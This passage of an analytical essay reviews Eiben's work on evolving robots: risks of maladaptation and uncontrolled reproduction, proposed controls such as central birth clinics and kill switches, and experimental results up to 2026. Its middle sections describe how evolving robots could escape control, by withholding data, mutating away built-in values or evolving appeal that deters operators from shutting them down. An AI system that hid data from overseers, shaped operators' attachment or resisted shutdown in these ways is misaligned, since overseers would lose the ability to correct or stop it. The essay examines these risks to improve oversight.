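Maladaptation seems the most realistic of the three, because simulated robots already exploit bugs in the simulator, and physical robots could also find unwanted ways to score well. Multiplication would require fabricators far more productive than any yet built, or robots that can reproduce without them. Domination is the most speculative. The argument that animal-level intelligence is enough does little to support it, since a robot only as intelligent as a wasp is unlikely to become a benevolent guardian.

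Eiben and colleagues propose three kinds of control. A central reproduction facility could count the robots, limit daily production, test newborns before release and stop evolution altogether. Simulations could warn where evolution was heading. Designers could also build values into the robots, such as not wanting to reproduce independently. Eiben and colleagues admit that real-world evolution cannot currently be predicted, but point out that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. However, a laboratory that produces two robots a day would learn about its errors much more slowly than weather forecasters, who can check the previous day's prediction every day.

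Because the robots change, a control that works on one generation may fail on a later one. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

The first is technical. Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the facility, which the authors consider very unlikely, or stop sharing data about themselves, which they consider more realistic. They suggest controlling the supply of an essential ingredient to prevent reproduction outside the facility, and fitting a compulsory flight recorder to keep the data available.

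Built-in values could also mutate. A robot that does not want to reproduce independently may have a descendant that does, so people would have to check every newborn's values as well as its skills. They could also test genotypes for safety before building the robots and destroy any that fail, as a third genotype filter. This would take few resources, but it only works if someone can recognise a genotype that would produce dangerous motives, which is much harder than recognising one that lacks a motor.

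Finally, robots might evolve to be lovable. If big eyes or charming sounds persuade people to give a robot more energy or let it reproduce, selection will favour those traits, even if no robot intends to manipulate anyone. An operator who has grown attached to a robot might then hesitate to use the switch. Eiben and colleagues add that if people come to regard the robots as a form of life, they may wonder whether shutting down their evolution is morally more like turning off a machine or killing a living being.

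This makes one of Eiben's public reassurances look weak. On its page about robots taking over, VU Amsterdam quotes him as saying that robots are no threat because they "do not act out of self-preservation like humans do". This may be true of his present robots, but in the 2021 paper he describes a mature robot as one that tries to survive. An environment that removes poorly adapted robots will also tend to favour those that protect themselves. His other reassurance, the central birth clinic, is much stronger because it does not depend on what the robots are like.

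In the ethics paper, Eiben and his co-authors also consider who would be responsible for any harm. They borrow a two-part test: the system must follow human interests, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and why it matters morally. They think central reproduction and prediction would do much to meet the first part, but concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second. That lack of understanding is a better reason to call for a science of evolving robots than the one Eiben gives in "Real-World Robot Evolution".

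### A switch on another planet

Eiben wants every physical evolving system to have a shutdown option. He also wants robots to evolve on other planets without direct human oversight, and told Rijcken that such a colony would be neither directed nor controlled. Taken literally, these demands conflict, but people on Earth could let the colony run itself day to day and keep the ability to stop the factory by remote command. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which hardly matters if a robot takes hours to build.

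It would be harder to know when to send the command. The operators would depend on data from the colony, and according to the ethics paper, the more realistic way for robots to escape control is to stop sharing their data. If data stopped arriving from Mars, the operators couldn't go and look, as they could in a laboratory, and might not be able to tell whether the robots had escaped control or an antenna had broken.

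The factory would also have to remain the only one. Eiben told Geluk that robots should never be able to build or modify birth clinics. But the colony he described to Rijcken would have to survive for a long time and then perhaps build houses, and its factory would surely need repairs. Robots that could do all this would have many of the skills needed to build a second factory. The mission's planners might even want a second one, since one breakdown could otherwise end reproduction. On Earth, a single point of failure is a sensible precaution, because people can repair the fabricator if they want it back.

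A switch that stops reproduction unless people act to continue it would suit a distant colony better. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben considered whether to prevent evolution in self-replicating machines made from local materials on the Moon. *Life without organic molecules* notes that such machines would need sodium chloride, which is scarce on the Moon, so people could halt replication by withholding salt from Earth. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* counts this among its kill switches. Withholding salt requires no signal or cooperation from the robots, although it would act slowly if they had a large stock.

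Eiben's organ bank could serve the same purpose if the colony had to import its processors. But Nitschke and Eiben imagine factories that dismantle each generation and reuse the parts, possibly indefinitely. A fixed stock of processors would then limit how many robots could exist at once but not the number of generations, so it would prevent a plague of robots but not maladaptation. The other version of Eiben's planetary factory, which makes its robots from local soil and gases, might not even limit how many robots could exist at once.

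Self-sufficiency is the reason for sending the colony, but the more self-sufficient it is, the less control people have over it. A breeding farm doesn't have this conflict, because people there choose the parents and can stop building robots. A failed switch might harm nobody while the planet is empty, but in the plan that Research Outreach describes, people eventually move into the settlement, among robots that have been evolving for years with nobody there to inspect them.

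## What experiments have shown since 2021

### The fabricator at work

In October 2024, almost two years after ARE ended, project members including Eiben published *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff et al., 2024). The paper reports how the project's equipment performed, describing a working Robot Fabricator, called RoboFab, and a first trial of hybrid evolution. It is the closest available test of Eiben's 2021 paper.

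RoboFab printed a robot's skeleton in 4 hours and 3 minutes on average. The print bed then needed about 25 minutes to cool before the robot arm could pull the skeleton off, and attaching the remaining organs took 3 to 6 minutes. Making a robot therefore took about four and a half hours, much less than the 12 hours Eiben had assumed.

Buchanan and colleagues estimate that one fabricator with one printer would need 23 months to make 1,000 robots, longer than Eiben's 501 days. Eiben's imaginary fabricator never stops, but the real one needs supervision, so it would run only during working hours and make about ten robots a week. If it ran day and night, it could make 1,000 robots in about six months. The need for supervision therefore adds more time than the slow printing does. Two fabricators with three printers each could make 1,000 robots in four months of working days.

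RoboFab needs supervision because its arm picks up each part from a fixed position and cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Only 11 of 20 assemblies went right. In four of the failures the arm could not grip a part, usually because a person had put it in slightly the wrong place, and in three a cable did not plug in properly. One mistake can also spoil every later step. Brodbeck's arm succeeded far more often, but it only had to glue cubes together.

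The 23-month estimate assumes that nothing goes wrong. If every failed assembly wasted a production slot, making 1,000 working robots would take about three and a half years. A camera on the arm would probably prevent many of the failures, but in 2024 the team still thought that, for the near future, a person would have to watch the assembly.

### Why so many robots were rings

The fabricator also restricted what evolution could design. In *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (2023), Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, again including Eiben, distinguish the robots that a genetic code can specify from the much smaller set that a laboratory can build and run reliably. They present the paper as a list of lessons from the attempt and warn readers not to treat ARE as a successful system to copy.

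The print bed was 28 cm across, and the base for the robot's computer and battery took up a 13 cm square in the middle, so evolution could shape only a margin of about 7.5 cm around it. The underside had to be flat because the printer builds upwards from a flat bed, although the underside is where a robot's shape matters most on rough ground. Many of the evolved robots were flat rings with organs attached. One rare exception had a wedge-shaped body that nudged it around the corners of obstacles, so it didn't need to sense them.

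Electricity was a bigger problem than the team had expected. A simulated motor gets all the power it wants, but in a real robot the voltage drops as current flows through the cables, and if it drops too far, the electronics restart and the robot malfunctions. ARE's cables had a resistance of about 1 ohm, so each amp of current cost 1 volt per cable. In a leg with two joints, the current for the outer joint has to pass through both cables. If the inner joint draws I₁ amps and the outer one I₂, the total drop in volts is

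I₁ + 2I₂,

and the system could tolerate a drop of only 2 volts. Half an amp for the outer joint therefore used up as much of the allowance as a whole amp for the inner one. In practice, a robot could have no more than four weight-bearing legs, with two joints each. The team had made matters worse by choosing a relatively weak type of battery, partly because it hoped that the robots would one day recharge themselves unattended.

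ARE also tried the genotype filter that Eiben had recommended. According to Angus and colleagues, it removed so many robots that whole family lines died out and a few survivors took over the population. Repairing faulty designs preserved more variety but weakened the link between genes and bodies, so a small mutation might change nothing or change the robot drastically. They give no measurements of these effects. A genetic code that rarely produces unbuildable robots would avoid both problems, but such a code usually allows a narrower range of shapes.

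### Four rounds of hybrid evolution

The hybrid trial had four rounds. Each began with ten separate simulated populations, which together produced 500 designs. The team picked five designs that combined high scores with unusual bodies, built them, and put them in an arena about two metres square. Barriers divided the arena, and its floor had 64 tiles. A robot's score was the share of tiles it visited.

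Each physical robot first made ten attempts with the controller it had used in simulation. It then tried 80 random variations of that controller, and the best of these got another ten attempts. The robot's fitness was its average result over those last ten. The team ranked the five robots by fitness and by how varied their mutated offspring would be. The top robot supplied the starting genotype for four of the next ten simulated populations, and the second, third and fourth robots supplied it for three, two and one.

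With their original controllers, the physical robots did much better in the second round than in the first, but worse again in the third. Buchanan and colleagues suspect that the simulation had moved towards designs that worked poorly in reality, or towards robots that started badly but learned well. The second explanation is plausible because the team selected parents by their scores after learning, so nothing directly rewarded a good start. When the team compared robots of the same rank across rounds, the overall trend was upwards.

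The trial completed the cycle, which nobody had done before with robots of this kind. But it was a single run with 20 physical robots and had no comparison run without physical feedback, so it can't show that building the robots improved the later designs.

The report does not describe the crossbreeding that ARE had planned, in which a child would have one simulated and one physical parent. A simulated population instead started with mutated copies of a single physical robot. Simulated and physical evolution also alternated rather than running at the same time, with a round of simulation between each set of physical robots and the next. Evolution therefore happened mostly in simulation, and regular tests of physical robots influenced where the search went next.

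### A different reality gap for every robot

To study the reality gap, the team compared six robots that had performed about equally well in simulation, where each visited 14 to 18 tiles. On the real floor, the legged robots did better on average than the wheeled ones, which kept getting stuck in the small gaps and ridges between tiles. However, the legged robots were less consistent from one attempt to the next.

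The team then tried 100 variations of each robot's controller. All six robots improved, and the wheeled ones seemed to improve the most. Buchanan and colleagues point out that selection would probably favour legs if it happened before learning and wheels if it happened afterwards. The timing of Eiben's infant examination could therefore determine what kind of body evolves, as well as how many good bodies survive.

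A test of six chosen robots on one floor can't establish that legs generally transfer better than wheels, and a smoother floor might have given the opposite result. But the differences between bodies make it harder to correct a simulator, because an adjustment that makes it accurate for one body may not work for another, and evolution keeps producing new bodies.

### When learning is worth the trouble

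All six robots benefited from learning, but this only weakly supports Eiben's claim that evolving robots must learn, because almost any robot will do better if it can try 100 controllers and keep the best. Learning also uses tests that could have gone to new bodies, and the important question is which use produces better robots.

Whether learning is worthwhile depends on whether bodies or tests are scarcer. In simulations that Luo and Stuurman reported with Eiben in 2021, newborn robots with up to ten modules learned to walk towards targets in three directions. The first generation with learning was as good, on average, as robots without learning were after 30 generations. But learning used many more tests per robot, so after 150,000 tests the system with learning had created 500 robots and the one without had created 50,000. At that point, the average robot was slightly better without learning,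 but the best robot was much better with it.

The number of robots matters most to anyone with a fabricator. At ten robots a week, a fabricator would take about a year to build 500 and 96 years to build 50,000.

*More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2024), from the University of Oslo, found that the benefit of learning also depends on the terrain. Simulated robots moved over flat ground or over hills 35 cm high. Some got a single trial, and others got 30 or 50 trials to learn. Learning helped on both terrains when the researchers compared equal numbers of bodies. After equal numbers of tests, it made little difference on flat ground but gave a significant advantage on the hills. The study had only five runs of each version. The robots with a single trial also used random controllers instead of inherited ones,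 so the advantage of learning might shrink if controllers could evolve.

The same researchers fixed that weakness in a larger study, *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2025). They let controllers evolve in every version and ran each version 12 times. Every generation had 200 new robots, which crossed rough simulated ground for 30 seconds. In the versions with learning, each robot had 30 trials. The study also compared two ways of choosing survivors: keeping the best of the parents and offspring, or replacing all the parents with their offspring. The table shows distance scores after 166 generations. The middle column is for robots that evolved without learning and then had 500 learning trials each at the end.

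| Survivors | Evolution alone | Evolution, then learning at the end | Learning in every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of parents and offspring | 8.81 | 11.10 | 12.77 |
| Offspring only | 8.75 | 9.67 | 11.81 |

Learning in every generation clearly outperformed evolution alone when both used the same number of bodies. It brought no significant improvement in performance when both used the same number of tests, because evolution alone could then run for many more generations. Replacing all the parents kept the population more varied but somewhat reduced performance, and learning made up for part of that loss.

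The middle column shows that when the best robots survived, learning at the end closed more than half of the gap with about a tenth of the learning trials. This would be attractive in a simulator, where every trial uses computing time. In a laboratory, 30 trials of 30 seconds take only 15 minutes, while building the robot takes four and a half hours, so Eiben's infancy still looks like the better choice there. Learning makes each physical robot more useful, but this kind of evolution remains impractical because both options required 33,200 bodies, which would take RoboFab 64 years to build at ten a week.

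### Inheriting what a parent learned

Eiben had also reported promising results from Lamarckian inheritance. But what the parents learned may be out of date by the time the offspring are born. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) tested this in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* with simulated two-dimensional soft robots, each made from up to 25 blocks. They used two learning methods and ran each version 20 times for 100 generations.

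On rugged ground, Lamarckian inheritance helped even when the terrain changed from one generation to the next, presumably because a way of walking that works on one set of bumps also works on another. The researchers then put the robots on flat ground and reversed the direction of the goal in every generation. What the parents had learned was now exactly wrong, and robots did better if they inherited only an unlearned starting point. When the researchers added a sensor that showed the robot which way to go, Lamarckian inheritance worked better again, since parents could learn to follow the sensor rather than to go in a fixed direction.

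This fits Eiben's argument that useful robots need sensors. It also means that Lamarckian inheritance is a reasonable default for a robot in a rain forest, where most changes would probably be more like new bumps than a reversed goal. But the robots in the study had the advantage that every block used the same small controller, so a child could use its parent's controller whatever its shape. A child with wheels can't so easily use what a parent with legs has learned.

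### Designing in simulation and building a few

By late 2024, ARE had a fabricator and an arena where robots could learn, but these did not yet form an EvoSphere that could run by itself. That November, Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues, including Eiben, still described the Triangle of Life as a "roadmap" in *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop* (2024).

Le Goff, Smith and Hart (2026), two of whom are ARE researchers, used the project's parts in simulation in *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity*. They tested 10,000 designs in each run, using a simpler genetic code for the body and an algorithm that keeps the best robot of each kind, even if other kinds are better. On flat ground this gave about 3,900 kinds of robot per run, compared with about 480 for their older method, but the best robots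 explored no better than before. Most of the top robots had wheels on flat ground and one to three legs on cracked ground. Eiben's rain forest example also involved the choice between wheels and legs. The researchers built none of these robots, and RoboFab would need about 19 years to build the designs from one run.

There are also more alternatives to evolution than there were in 2021. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews over a hundred recent studies of designing bodies and brains together, many of which use other methods. Some use simulators that can calculate how a small change to the body would affect performance. Eiben had argued that evolution is useful because it doesn't need this information. That is still an advantage in the real world, but it matters less if engineers can do most of the design work in a simulator that provides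 the information.

Evolved designs can work well when people build only the best ones. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern University evolved robots with up to five limbs and 25 joints to handle objects. They evolved and trained the robots entirely in simulation, then printed and assembled five. One picked up unfamiliar objects in about 80% of attempts, and another pulled a cube out of a pipe as reliably as it had in simulation. A two-fingered robot turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation but 1.39 in reality, which was still almost twice as fast as the best earlier evolved design. A four-fingered one could turn cubes but failed with every other test object. The reality gap was still large, but several of the robots were useful despite it. Guo and colleagues write that without simulation, evolution remains prohibitively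 expensive for all but the simplest robots, and they cite Brodbeck's 2015 robot as an example of a simple one.

In *RoboBuilder* (2026), Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT used AI agents instead of evolution to design robots. The agents, which ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had to use toy-like bricks, gears and motors to design robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap and a rope, each at three levels of difficulty. People then built 135 of the robots by hand. Building, repairing and testing them took an estimated 240 hours, or less than two hours per robot.

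The first results showed the reality gap. Fifteen designs had passed in a simulator based on published data about the parts, but none crossed the real obstacles in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped and joints came apart. One of the agents then asked for measurements of the parts and used videos of the failures to correct the simulator. One type of pin resisted turning with less than a fifth of the assumed force. With the corrected simulator, 73% of the designs that passed at the two easier levels also worked in reality. The agents watched videos of the remaining failures and redesigned those robots, which raised the figure to 93%.

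Nehme and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm. With 30 simulations per task, it solved nothing, while the agents solved 98% of the easiest tasks when they could also use a custom printed part. With ten times as many simulations, the search methods solved at most 20% of the easiest tasks. By the usual standards, these are too few trials for a fair test of evolution, but Eiben himself wrote that physical evolution would fail unless it needed very few robots. The agents succeeded with few trials because they already had a good deal of engineering knowledge, such as that a wheel can have spokes, which evolution has to discover.

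The agents did much worse at the harder levels and when one robot had to cross every obstacle. The robots followed timed programs and did not react to their surroundings. The researchers could also measure the obstacles and copy them in a simulator, which would be much harder with a rain forest.

These results strengthen Eiben's case for testing robots in the real world, since fifteen designs passed in simulation but none worked when people built them. But they weaken his case for having robots reproduce there. The MIT group built 135 robots by hand, and the agents corrected most of the failures at the two easier levels without any robot reproducing. An AI agent could supply the designs even for Eiben's factory on another planet.
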